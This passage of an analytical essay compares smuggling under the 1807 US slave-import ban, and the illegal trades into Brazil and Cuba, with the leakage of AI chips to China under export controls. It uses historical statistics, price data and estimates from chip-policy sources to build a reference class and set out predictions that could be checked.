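| United States | 1808 | 1825–1850 | 10,000 to 20,000 | 400 to 800 |
| Cuba | 1820 | 1820–1850 | 387,966 | about 12,500 |
| Brazil | 1831 | 1831–1851 | 743,793 | about 35,400 |

The American row uses the same estimates as the leakage rate. Marques, who supplies the Cuban and Brazilian totals, would put the American figure much lower, because he thinks fewer than 1,000 people arrived in the United States directly from Africa between 1820 and the Civil War.

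### Births in place of imports

American law made the child of an enslaved mother the property of her owner. In the 1830s, births among enslaved people exceeded deaths by about 48,000 a year, more people than smugglers landed annually in Brazil. By the 1850s the yearly increase was about 75,000, more than slave ships brought to Brazil in 1829, the busiest year of its legal trade.

Engerman, Sutch and Wright, in *Slavery*, put the growth of the enslaved population in the United States at more than 2% a year for half a century and call it unique among the slave societies of the Americas. Slaveholders in Cuba and Brazil depended on new arrivals to maintain the enslaved population. Most captives on slave ships were male, so a population with many recent arrivals had fewer mothers, and work on sugar plantations killed people quickly. By 1840, the numbers of enslaved men and women in the United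 States were almost equal.

Most of these people lived far from the new cotton land. Virginia and Maryland had worn-out tobacco land, while Alabama, Mississippi and Louisiana had new cotton land and few workers, so slaveholders and traders moved people south and west. According to figures that Marques quotes, they took only about 5,000 people from the Chesapeake region to the lower Mississippi valley between 1790 and 1810, but 120,000 in the 1810s. He puts the number moved between 1820 and 1860 at more than 875,000.

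The table combines a textbook chapter, Macmillan's *The Upper South Exports Slaves*, with Sutch's population and price series from *Slave prices, value of the slave stock, and annual estimates*. The prices are ten-year averages for healthy men aged 18 to 30 sold in New Orleans.

| Decade | Enslaved people in the US at its end | People sold or moved out of Virginia | Average price in New Orleans |
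|---|---|---|---|
| 1811–1820 | 1.54 million | 75,000 | $764 |
| 1821–1830 | 2.01 million | 75,000 | $629 |
| 1831–1840 | 2.49 million | nearly 120,000 | $898 |
| 1841–1850 | 3.20 million | about 85,000 | $711 |
| 1851–1860 | 3.95 million | about 85,000 | $1,219 |

Virginia alone lost about 440,000 people in this way, many of them from places where their families had lived for three or four generations. Its enslaved population grew by only a quarter between 1810 and 1860, while Mississippi's rose from 17,088 to 436,631.

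Historians disagree about how many of these people changed owners. Marques writes that traders sold most of them, while Engerman and colleagues cite newer work that divides the total about equally between sales and moves with an owner. Either route supplied a Mississippi planter with workers without any risk from the customs service.

### Slaveholders who gained from the ban

The ban protected slave sellers in Virginia and Maryland from competition, since a reopened African trade would have lowered the prices they received. According to TIME, travellers in the 1830s reported that selling people had become Chesapeake slaveholders' most reliable source of income.

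Slaveholders who never sold anyone also had an interest in high prices. Sutch values all the enslaved people in the country at $291 million in 1805 and $3.06 billion in 1860. If imports had cut prices by a tenth in 1860, owners would have lost about $300 million on paper. Planters who wanted to expand, and white farmers who held no slaves, would have gained from lower prices.

Southern votes changed in line with these interests. In 1807 Southern congressmen fought severe penalties for importers, but in 1820 they supported the death penalty for slave traders, in a bill that Charles Fenton Mercer of Virginia wrote. Engerman and colleagues think that the natural growth of the enslaved population was "surely not unrelated" to the South's acceptance of the ban.

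Marques argues that, besides profit, Southerners wanted to separate slavery at home from the Atlantic trade, which British abolitionists were attacking. Mississippi made the same distinction in an 1822 law. Slaveholders could bring in enslaved people born and living in the United States, except criminals, but owed $1,000 for each person from abroad. The profits of Virginian sellers cannot explain why Mississippi voted for that law, because the state bought far more people than it sold.

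### Governments that let the trade continue

Brazil's 1831 law was stricter on paper than the 1807 Act. It declared every captive landed illegally to be free. It also set prison terms of three to nine years for everyone from the ship's crew to the planter who bought the captives, whereas the American law never made buyers liable to prison.

Landings fell at first. Smugglers brought in 46,192 people from 1831 to 1834, fewer than legal traders had landed in 1830 alone. The historian Leslie Bethell attributes the drop to a glut, because planters had known the ban was coming and had bought ahead, as planters in Charleston had before 1808. Marques adds that some Brazilian officials seriously tried to enforce the law.

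Coffee growing weakened political support for Brazil's 1831 ban on slave imports. From 1834, town councils in the coffee districts asked parliament to revoke the law, and the politicians who later formed the Conservative Party wanted to protect planters' ownership of people landed illegally. The law remained in place, but smugglers landed about 700,000 people between 1835 and 1851, or about 41,000 a year. American consumers bought most of the coffee.

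In 1850 British warships attacked slave ships in Brazilian waters, and the Brazilian government, close to war with Britain, passed a new law that September and enforced it. Marques records a few landings in 1851 and two in 1852. The second ship in 1852, the *Camargo*, landed 500 people south of Rio de Janeiro that December under Captain Nathaniel Gordon, whom the United States hanged ten years later. The police searched the plantations for the first time but found only 38 of the 500. A court acquitted the powerful planter whom prosecutors charged, but Marques knows of no successful voyage afterwards.

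Planters still wanted captives. The American minister in Rio reported that the price of an enslaved person had doubled and that one successful cargo could make a smuggler's fortune. The trade ended because the Brazilian government had begun to act against landings and buyers, and British warships would probably have returned if it had stopped doing so.

Spain had promised Britain by treaty to end the slave trade to Cuba in 1820. In 1825 it gave the captain general, who governed the island, absolute powers, including control over the illegal trade. A leading slave trader, Joaquín Gómez, had proposed strengthening the office. One captain general refused to publish a statement from Madrid that illegally imported Africans had a right to freedom. The writer José Antonio Saco, a critic of the trade, had to leave the island.

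Spain had a reason not to press Cuba to end the slave trade, because slaveholders there hinted that they would seek independence or join the United States if Madrid interfered. Landings of captives fell in the 1840s, after hurricanes destroyed the coffee crop and sugar prices dropped, and while one captain general, Gerónimo Valdés, tried to restrict the trade, but they later rose again. As late as 1863, Cuban officers captured a steamer that had brought in more than 1,000 captives. The trade ended in the 1860s, after the American Civil War had removed the prospect of Cuba joining a slaveholding United States and deprived slave traders of the US flag, their main protection.

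### Why smuggling into the United States fell after 1820

Historians agree that smuggling fell, but the size of the fall depends on how many landings officials missed in the 1810s.

Natural growth of the enslaved population cannot explain why smuggling declined after the 1810s, because the population grew almost as fast in that decade, when smuggling peaked, as in the 1820s. It does explain why smuggling stayed small compared with Brazil's throughout the period. From about 1815, the interstate slave trade made that growth more useful to cotton planters.

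Falling prices probably helped reduce smuggling. A field hand in New Orleans cost $1,065 in 1818 and $542 in 1827, after a financial panic had ended the cotton boom. But when the price reached $1,322 in 1837, no comparable wave of smuggling into the United States followed. Planters bought enslaved people from Virginia instead, and the outflow from that state was higher in the 1830s than in any other decade.

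Smugglers lost two border markets, Spanish Florida and Galveston. Texas remained foreign territory until 1845, but most of the captives smugglers took there in the 1830s seem to have stayed there. A foreign port next door was therefore not enough to revive the old traffic into the United States.

Texas lacked the privateers who had supplied most of the captives smuggled in the 1810s. Privateers paid nothing for the people they captured at sea, while a smuggler in the 1830s had to buy captives in Cuba. The wars that gave privateers their commissions were ending by the mid-1820s, and the American government had also begun to punish them. From 1815 to the middle of 1819, prosecutors indicted 13 men for piracy and convicted none. In the second half of 1819 they convicted 22 of 23. The navy and other authorities claimed to have seized or destroyed 29 pirate vessels off Cuba and Puerto Rico in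 the year to September 1822.

Those convictions contrast with the acquittals of slave smugglers. Pirates robbed American merchants, who complained loudly to the government, and jurors in port cities had reasons to side with the merchants. Prosecutors thus damaged the smuggling routes by charging the smugglers' suppliers with a different crime.

The fall is harder to attribute to the death penalty of 1820. Marques thinks the penalty dissuaded many Americans from financing slave voyages, and evidence of such investors almost disappears after that year. *Selling Misery Abroad*, Commonplace's review of the book based on his dissertation, presents this as a correction to Du Bois and to historians who dismissed the laws. But most American investors had already withdrawn by 1811. American ships, captains and flags also returned to the trade with Cuba and Brazil from the late 1830s under the same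 death penalty, which was a weak deterrent when a trade was profitable and juries were lenient.

Ordinary fines may have mattered more near the border. Around 1821, six men in Louisiana had to pay $115,000 for transporting about ninety Africans. That was nearly $1,300 a person, when a prime field hand sold for $864. A few judgments that large would have frightened a planter who could instead buy someone lawfully from a Virginian trader.

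The end of privateering therefore best explains the timing, and the legal supply of enslaved people best explains why nobody replaced the privateers. The loss of Florida and the stricter laws strengthened both effects.

### What the 1850s prices show

The price of a field hand doubled from $756 in 1850 to $1,513 in 1860, as British mills bought more cotton. Births could not quickly increase the supply, because a child born in 1850 would not be a grown field hand until the late 1860s. If smugglers had been able to bring in captives freely, the arrivals would have held the price down.

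The captives whom the *Rebecca* landed in Cuba in 1859 were worth a little over $330 each, while Sutch puts the average value of an enslaved person in the United States that year, including children and the old, at $801. The difference between comparable people was smaller, because newly arrived Africans sold for less than people who already spoke English and knew the work. Even so, a gap this large, with Cuba only a short voyage from Louisiana, also suggests that the ban still kept most captives out.

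High prices also divided white Southerners. The share of Southern families that owned enslaved people fell from 36% in 1830 to 25% in 1860. Leonidas Spratt, later a defence lawyer in the *Echo* case, bought a Charleston newspaper in 1853 to argue for reopening the African trade. In 1856 the governor of South Carolina also called for reopening it, arguing that slavery would survive only if more white people owned slaves and that cotton growers needed cheaper labour to keep dominating the world market.

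The campaign to reopen the trade failed even in the South. The legislatures of South Carolina, Georgia and Louisiana came close to approving some form of import but did not, and in December 1856 the US House of Representatives condemned the idea by 183 votes to 8. A New York newspaper assured the governor of Virginia that the price of the people his state sold would not fall. The British consul in Charleston reported in 1859 that most Southerners still opposed reopening the trade, though he doubted that this would last.

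Most campaigners for legal imports wanted the South to leave the Union, and some hoped the issue would split the Democratic Party, so their numbers are a poor measure of the demand for labour. Still, planters would have had little reason to campaign if they could easily buy smuggled captives. The constitution that the seceding states wrote in 1861 kept the ban on imports from Africa. It also gave their congress the power to stop purchases from slave states outside the Confederacy, which put pressure on Virginia to join.

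### Chips made in China

A Chinese company that wants more computing power has lawful but imperfect alternatives to smuggling. The table compares these alternatives with smuggling at the end of 2025, using ChinaTalk's estimates for the lawful sources and Epoch AI's for smuggling.

| Source of computing | H100e |
|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,030,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
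| Smuggled | 660,000 |

Lawful sources supplied 3.6 times as much computing power as smugglers did. In the 1830s, natural growth of the enslaved population in the United States added 60 to 120 times as many people a year as smugglers brought in.

Huawei is the main Chinese supplier. Its Ascend 910C, the leading domestic chip in 2025, has about four-fifths of the H100's processing power. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, equivalent to about 160,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's figure is much higher, partly because it covers other Chinese companies and earlier years. Kessler also had a reason to stress how well the controls were working.

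Two shortages limited production. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the machines that print the finest circuits because the Dutch government does not let ASML sell them to China. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and BIS restricted sales of it to China in December 2024.

Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that a Huawei system of 384 chips had about 1.7 times the computing capacity of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system but drew nearly four times the power. A company with cheap electricity can accept the higher power use, as long as it can get the chips.

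Software is another obstacle because most AI code runs on Nvidia's programming tools. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips. It then went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. The Blackwell traces in six Chinese models released since April 2026 suggest that leading companies still preferred Nvidia's chips for training.

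### Weaker chips and the H20 ban

Nvidia's weaker models were the closest lawful substitute for its restricted ones. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on the H20 before April 2025, for about 220,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing power. That is about $82,000 per H100e, while the servers in the Super Micro case cost about $18,000 per H100e before any smuggler's markup.

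Chinese buyers did not overpay by that much, because H100e counts only processing speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. A model answering questions spends much of its time reading its parameters from memory, so an H20 could do that work about as well as an H100. It was much worse for training, where processing speed matters more. Stopping H20 sales therefore created a shortage mostly of chips for running models.

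Washington stopped Nvidia's H20 sales to China in April 2025. Over the next three months, dealers in China sold more than $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips, according to the *Financial Times*. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100 equivalents. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the ten weeks or so before the ban, or about 56,000 H100 equivalents by the same conversion.

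Some of the demand for smuggled chips would have existed even if the H20 had stayed legal. Dealers had been selling them before April, and buyers most wanted the B200, a much stronger chip that had only recently become widely available. The figures therefore do not show that smugglers replaced most of the lost H20s.

There is better evidence from July, when grey-market demand appeared to fall after Washington said it would allow H20 sales again, according to Epoch AI. Buyers seem to have held off because they expected legal chips. This suggests that legal and smuggled chips are substitutes for at least some customers, though the evidence comes from dealers and nobody has measured how many buyers waited.

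Few legal chips then reached China. The Chinese government restricted H20 imports, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, about 1% of the sales in the weeks before the ban. Epoch AI could not tell whether grey-market demand recovered.

### Renting computing abroad

Renting chips abroad was generally legal until November 2026. The customer paid no smuggler's premium and could not lose a shipment at the border, and the data centre's owner bought the chips and kept them running. But the customer had to send its data out of China, and the provider or a foreign government could cut off its access.

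Not every buyer could legally rent computing, because cloud companies had to check customers against American sanctions lists and could not supply some military users. Those users, perhaps including some of the defence-linked institutions that C4ADS found, may keep looking for smuggled chips however much computing is available to rent.

The November 2026 rule makes renting harder for everyone else. Chinese companies would need about 1,350 separate, unlinked data centres to rent 1.03 million H100e without exceeding the rule's limit of about 760 H100e. Large customers will therefore depend on licences, the exemption for recommendation systems or providers that break the rule. Operators that already serve Chinese customers and miss the February deadline for a licence will "face future export restrictions", according to the text quoted by Morrison Foerster.

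If BIS refuses most of those licences, some customers will look for smuggled chips instead. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 480,000 H100e into China in 2025. If a tenth of the rented computing became demand for smuggled chips, that would add 103,000 H100e, or 21% of the 2025 figure, and a quarter would add 54%. Smugglers may not be able to find that many chips, in which case the price in China would rise instead.

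The rule could also reduce smuggling. A cloud company such as Megaspeed can buy thousands of servers without raising suspicion as long as it appears to rent them out lawfully. Such a buyer has more to explain once operators have to identify their customers' parent companies.

### Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips

China's government has no reason to enforce American law, but it has limited purchases of Nvidia chips for reasons of its own. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips contained a way for outsiders to control them. The *Financial Times* reported that in September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another model Nvidia had made for China.

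In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Washington's approval of the much stronger H200 did not immediately reopen the market. In its February 2026 annual report, Nvidia wrote that it had a licence to ship small amounts to China but had earned nothing from it, and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

These measures guarantee customers for Huawei and other domestic suppliers while their chips are still weaker than Nvidia's. Those suppliers therefore gain when Nvidia's lawful sales fall, as American slaveholders gained from the end of legal imports. Beijing must weigh that gain against the needs of China's AI companies, which want the best chips for training.

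Smuggling could rise or fall as a result. Blocking the H20 takes away a lawful substitute, which should push some buyers towards smuggled chips. But the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that Chinese customs officers had begun checking semiconductor shipments at major ports, at first for the models made for China and later for all advanced chips. Stricter checks would make smuggling harder, because smugglers cannot show an American licence and often misdescribe their cargo.

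Brazil's government ended its illegal slave trade only when police pursued landings and inland buyers as well as ships. The reported Chinese measures apply only at ports and at the purchasing offices of large companies, and they leave the resale of restricted chips inside China legal.

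## How well the 1807 record predicts chip leakage

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between the chip controls and the 1807 ban. The closest is *Smuggler Nation* (2013), the political scientist Peter Andreas's history of illicit trade in America, which covers the smuggling of captives but came out nine years before the chip controls began. *Blind Justice* (2017), an article in a legal history journal, cites Andreas on smuggling into Texas. It says the American slave-trade laws eventually became the toughest in the world, but American ships still played a crucial part in supplying captives to Cuba and Brazil.

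Writers on chip controls have drawn lessons from other bans. Hwang (2026), in *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*, uses Prohibition to argue that a large price gap defeats enforcement. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), in the *Texas National Security Review*, uses the West's Cold War controls on trade with the Soviet Union to warn that today's allies will lose patience. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, use the same controls to argue for tracking chips. Lewis, in *H200*, recalls the 1990s limits on powerful computers and expects the chip controls to strengthen China's own industry.

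The argument from the 1807 ban therefore has no author to cite and has to be assembled here. In its simplest form it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Buyers will pay well above the lawful price for the banned goods.
2. Smugglers can bring the goods through nearby territory where the government behind the ban has little control.
3. Courts punish few smugglers.
4. Officers cannot inspect ships or buildings abroad unless a foreign government agrees.
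5. Therefore a large share of the goods will get through.

### Testing the premises

The claim about prices is true of chips, which Epoch AI says can resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, but not quite true of captives. A planter in Mississippi did not pay smugglers a premium, because he could legally buy a person from Virginia, and newly landed Africans sold for less. Slave smugglers profited from the gap between the price on Amelia Island and the price inland. Chip smugglers profit from the same kind of gap, so the claim holds for both bans if it is about the difference in price across the border. But a chip buyer who pays 50% extra has probably failed to find a lawful supply, whereas the planter wanted a lower price.

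If chips in restricted markets sell at a premium of 50 to 100%, the 25% duty on licensed H200 chips would equal a quarter to half of that premium. The duty would be trivial if the premium were several hundred percent, as Hwang estimates, but reported prices do not support that figure.

The claim about weakly controlled territory needs more revision, because today's transit countries are not havens like Amelia Island. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about where the machines would end up. After Washington announced the licence rule for five countries in November 2026, Singapore's government said it did not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to break other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Still, these governments have less reason than Washington to look for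 diverted servers, because strict checks would drive customers away from a regional data-centre industry that CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes as booming.

Proximity also matters less than it did. The old routes needed a river crossing or a short voyage, but chips travel by air, so a smuggler can use any country with a freight airport and a plausible buyer. Control is much better in today's transit countries than it was in Spanish Florida, but smugglers have many more countries to choose from.

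Few smugglers have been punished under either ban. The six federal AI chip cases have led to charges against seventeen people and one reported prison term, of a year and a day. CNAS (2025) reports that China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. According to an opinion article in CyberScoop, the federal government spent $122 million policing export controls in 2025, about a twentieth of the sum in the Super Micro case. Enforcement of the chip ban is increasing, though. All six cases date from August 2025 or later, and defendants have begun to plead guilty.

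Officers in both periods needed foreign consent, and the dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that consent is not enough. Consent may also be less necessary if owners have to send their chips in. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed that BIS keep a register of exported chips, pick some at random every two weeks and require their owners to mail them to the nearest American commercial office, with a deadline too short to fetch a chip back from China. An owner who sent nothing could face an investigation or an order barring further purchases.

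Random selection makes this cheap. If a share s of the registered chips has gone missing, one check misses the problem with probability 1 − s, and n checks all miss it with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip, BIS needs

n = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − s).

In CNAS's example, 10,000 chips are missing out of a million, so the missing share, s, is 1% and the number of checks needed, n, is 229. If 3% were missing, about the share of the world's computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates has been smuggled, 76 checks would be enough. The Africa Squadron could not sample this way because nobody had a list of slave ships. Chip checks would show that chips were missing but would not recover them, and a missing chip may have broken rather than been smuggled.

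### Why the conclusion does not follow

With those repairs, the four premises are roughly true of both bans, but they do not by themselves lead to heavy leakage. After 1808, the United States had a price gap, foreign territory next door, lenient juries and a navy that could not search foreign ships, yet the corrected leakage rate for the years after 1825 is only 13 to 16%.

A defender of the argument could reasonably dispute the low estimates for the 1810s, when the rate may have been anywhere from 15 to 40%, but the census rules out the enormous figures that congressmen quoted at the time.

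Brazil and Cuba are better guides to chip leakage than the United States. Their bans had the same weaknesses as the American one, and far more captives arrived. Smugglers landed about 41,000 people a year in Brazil from 1835 to 1851. Fewer than 75,000 had arrived in 1829, the busiest year of the legal trade, so if a legal trade would have continued at that pace, smuggling still brought in more than half as many people. The true share was probably higher, because traders in 1829 were rushing to beat the ban, although the later growth of coffee planting would have raised demand, which lowers the estimate. Cuba took in 15 to 30 times as many captives a year as the United States.

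The same four premises are thus compatible with a leakage rate of about a seventh and with one of more than half. The outcomes differ because of lawful supply and the attitude of the destination government, both of which the argument leaves out. The argument would be much stronger if it added that buyers have little lawful supply and that officials at the destination tolerate the trade. Brazil before 1850 would then be the main evidence for it, and the United States would be the contrasting case, where slaveholders had another supply.

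The three cases are a small sample, and they are not independent, because all three bans concerned the slave trade and the same traders, ships and flags often served both Cuba and Brazil. They can show that lawful supply and official tolerance affect leakage, but not how much leakage to expect from a given level of either.

### Which of the three markets China resembles

| | United States after 1808 | Brazil, 1835–1850 | Cuba after 1820 | China since 2022 |
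|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful supply for each unit smuggled | 60 to 120, from births in the 1830s | Very little, as births did not replace deaths | Very little, for the same reason | 3.6, including rented computing |
| Government at the destination | Banned the trade and enforced the ban weakly | Officials mostly let landings go ahead | Most governors let landings go ahead | Allows resale; limits some imports for its own reasons |
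| Leakage rate | 13 to 16% after 1825 | More than half | Unknown | About 15%, with a range of 7 to 36% |

China's lawful supply of chips puts it between the American and Brazilian cases, much closer to Brazil. Domestic production will not close the gap soon. Feith of the Hudson Institute cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while American companies will make the equivalent of 6.89 million. If Chinese buyers wanted a fifth as many chips as American companies produce, Huawei could meet about 5 to 12% of that demand.

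Hwang gives a more favorable figure, projecting that domestic chips would supply 30 to 40% of China's AI computing by 2026. Both figures can be right, because Hwang's is a share of the computing China has, and the shortage keeps that total small.

The November 2026 rule on remote access moves China closer to the Brazilian case. At the end of 2025, China's lawful sources supplied about 3.6 times as much computing as smugglers did. Without rented computing, they would have supplied about 2.1 times as much.

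China's government also resembles Brazil's in the 1840s more than the American government of the 1820s, because dealers in China can sell restricted chips openly. The comparison is imperfect, since Beijing limits some purchases of Nvidia chips for its own reasons. Brazil acted against the slave trade only after British warships forced it to, and nobody can put similar pressure on China.

China therefore looks most like Brazil, but its estimated leakage so far looks more like that of the United States. Either the estimate misses much of the smuggling, or chips are harder to smuggle in bulk than the comparison with captives suggests.

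### How the two bans differ, and which way each difference pushes

The largest difference between the two bans makes chip leakage higher. An import ban can still be enforced after the goods arrive, and American officials could legally pursue a smuggled captive to the plantation. They cannot follow a server into China, so an export ban has to stop it before it gets there. The slave trade to Brazil ended through enforcement after captives had landed.

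Export controls do have an advantage when there are few exporters. Slave traders could buy captives along thousands of miles of African coast, and privateers took them from whatever ship they met. Nvidia designs almost every chip smugglers want, and the chips are made mostly by one Taiwanese company and sold through a limited number of server makers. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, divides smuggling into four stages (buying the chips, evading customs, leaving port and transshipment) and lists eleven tactics. It recommends acting early, by certifying distributors and letting only approved freight companies carry the chips. Serial numbers help too, although smugglers can swap the stickers.

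So few sellers and numbered products should lower leakage, and probably more each year as investigators build up records.

Servers also need electricity, cooling and floor space, which makes a large front company easier to expose. Once smugglers had moved captives inland, the captives lived and worked on plantations like other enslaved people, and nothing about the plantation revealed their arrival. This difference reduces leakage through large front companies, but it doesn't help once the servers are in China, where their owner can run them openly.

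The need for servicing is a weaker obstacle to chip smuggling than it sounds. CNAS estimated in 2023 that about 5% of Nvidia's A100 chips in heavy use fail each year. Owners of smuggled chips cannot easily send them back to Nvidia, but Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen specialised in repairing them.

By CNAS's figures, chips' performance per dollar doubles roughly every two years, so the same money buys nearly three times as much computing after three years. Chinese companies therefore have to keep buying, which increases smuggling in any one year. But chips that reached China in 2024 will matter much less by 2030, and an enforcement agency that stopped smuggling for three years would have made up for most of its earlier failures. Failures to enforce the 1807 ban had longer effects, because the law held a smuggled captive and her children in slavery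 for life, so a landing in 1818 added to the enslaved population for generations.

Chips' small size favours smugglers. A small freight box can hide 609 H100 chips, according to a guide to smuggling tactics on the website The Republic of Agora (2024). At the guide's price of about $40,000 a chip, the box is worth $24 million. One of the chipmaking machines that China cannot buy from ASML fills 13 truck-sized containers. Slave smugglers needed a ship, guards, food and somewhere to keep people who might escape or attract neighbours' notice. The size advantage helps small dealers most, and it is smaller in practice than the freight box suggests because most of the chips in the known cases travelled inside servers that weigh more than 100 kilograms each.

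Jurors today should be more willing to convict chip smugglers than Charleston jurors were to convict slave smugglers, which lowers leakage. But companies have incentives that raise it. The import ban benefited slaveholders who sold people, whereas chip controls cost chip companies sales, and a server maker earns as much on a diverted server as on any other until the diversion is discovered. Fines give large firms a reason to check their sales more closely, which is probably why Super Micro's compliance team stopped shipments that the company's co-founder wanted to send.

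There is no good way to add these differences together. The unreachable buyers and the small number of manufacturers probably matter most, and they affect leakage in opposite directions. That may be why the estimated leakage of chips is well below Brazil's, even though the two markets look alike.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group of past cases from which a forecaster takes a rate. The chip controls belong to many reference classes, including trade bans, export controls, attempts to hold back a rival power and bans on goods that people badly want, and each gives a different forecast. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but that does not help much here. The narrowest class, export bans on advanced chips to a rival that cannot make its own, contains little besides the case in question, and the wider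 ones contain bans that failed or succeeded for unrelated reasons.

Prohibition is the precedent most people think of. From 1920 to 1933 the United States banned making, selling, transporting and importing alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level and recovered to 60 or 70% within several years. These figures are a poor guide to chip leakage, because much of the alcohol was made in American stills and kitchens, and Blackwell chips can't be made that way. Hwang's other example, the South Korean dramas smuggled into North Korea on USB drives, has the same problem, since a drama can be copied for almost nothing. Prohibition is more useful on timing. Drinking was lowest just after the ban and rose as suppliers got organised, and Epoch AI's estimates for smuggled chips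 also rise, from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025.

The Cold War export controls are a closer match for the chip controls. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. No treaty bound them, and each government enforced the lists itself. Of the 17 members, only the United States controlled the resale of its goods from one foreign country to another. Soviet buyers used false companies, bribed customs officials and routed goods through third countries. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to obtain Western technology. In the best-known case, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union milling machines that helped make its submarines quieter. The Japanese firm, Toshiba Machine, had turned the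 buyers down until it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment.

Nobody can calculate a leakage rate for CoCom, because nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have bought without it. Analysts measured the technological lag instead. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions cut America's lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Lag is an imperfect measure of leakage, since a country may obtain many machines and still fall behind. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that this happened to the Soviet Union because its industry could not absorb and spread what it obtained. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, the state tourist company and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all be pursuing the same IBM computer. Chinese companies are much better at using what they get, so a given amount of leakage should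 help them more.

Galeev and Sastry disagree with Kilcrease about whether CoCom worked, mainly because they hold it to different standards. Galeev and Sastry say that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Kilcrease (2026), in *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, compares 20 American campaigns of economic pressure, and rates the Cold War controls "mixed" and the controls on AI and chips a "success". She bases the second rating mostly on chipmaking, since she thinks China would need more than a decade to replace ASML's machines with its own. That is a reasonable judgement about whether China can make its own chips, but it is almost no help in forecasting smuggling.

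Other precedents are narrower. Since 2022 the United States and its allies have also restricted chip sales to Russia, and *The Impact of Semiconductor Sanctions on Russia* found that the trade continues, largely through distributors in China that ignore the sanctions. CNAS counted about $570 million of American chips going to Russia from Hong Kong and mainland China in 2022. This is the nearest case by product, but China, the transit country, refuses to cooperate, unlike Malaysia and Taiwan. In the 1990s, American limits on computer exports relied on a single performance threshold. Lewis recalls that buyers got around it by combining weaker chips, and that officials had to keep raising it as foreign chips improved. That precedent predicted Nvidia's H800 and H20 rather well, but Nvidia sold those chips lawfully.

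It makes sense to choose the reference class by the features that separated Brazil from the United States, which were lawful supply and the attitude of the destination government. The Soviet Union matches China best on these, since it had little access to comparable goods and its government organised the smuggling itself. But only the slave-trade bans provide leakage rates, from about 15% to more than half, and they differ from the chip controls in more ways than the Soviet case does. A forecaster could reasonably take the range from the slave trade and use the Cold War to judge what the leaked goods will be worth to the buyer.

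Applying the American leakage rate to a Chinese demand of 4.4 million H100e, a fifth of the world's capacity, would have predicted about 570,000 to 700,000 smuggled H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's middle estimate is 660,000. In October 2023, CNAS modelled the possible smuggling routes and enforcement at the time, rather than using a historical rate, and forecast that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried. Epoch AI's later estimates are several times higher, though still within the full range of CNAS's simulations, which ran from hundreds to hundreds of thousands.

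The match is partly luck. The 4.4 million figure is itself a guess, and the Brazilian rate would have given more than 2.4 million, well above the top of Epoch AI's range. Nothing in 2023 established which rate to use, and the similarity between the markets suggested Brazil's.

### Predictions that could be checked

The licence rule for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is a good test of the 1807 record's predictions, because it changes the routes and little else about the physical trade. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Secretary chose countries with a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The 1807 record suggests that smugglers will move elsewhere, as the Laffites did after the raid on Barataria.

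If chip smugglers do the same, China's recorded imports of expensive servers from Malaysia should fall during 2027, and imports from countries the rule doesn't cover, such as Vietnam, India or Japan, should rise by a similar amount. If the total from all these countries, including Malaysia, falls by a third or more, the rule has probably reduced smuggling as well as rerouting it. By the end of 2027, Chinese customs statistics should show which happened, unless smugglers start declaring the servers as something else.

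The price premium would help to separate the causes. The premium is how much more a smuggled chip costs in China than the same chip elsewhere.

| | Smugglers move fewer chips | Smugglers move more chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Premium rises** | Enforcement has cut the supply | Demand has grown, for example from customers who lost rented computing |
| **Premium falls** | Buyers have found lawful substitutes | Smugglers have found cheaper or safer routes |

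The five-country requirement should reduce the supply of smuggled chips, and the limits on remote access that came with it should increase demand for them. Both changes raise the premium but have opposite effects on quantity, so the precedent gives a firmer forecast for prices than for quantities. If BIS refuses most licences for data centres with Chinese customers, the premium on Blackwell servers should be clearly above its July 2025 level of 50% by the end of 2027. A premium that stayed at 50% or fell would suggest either that BIS was not enforcing the rule or that Chinese companies needed smuggled chips less than the comparison with Brazil implies.

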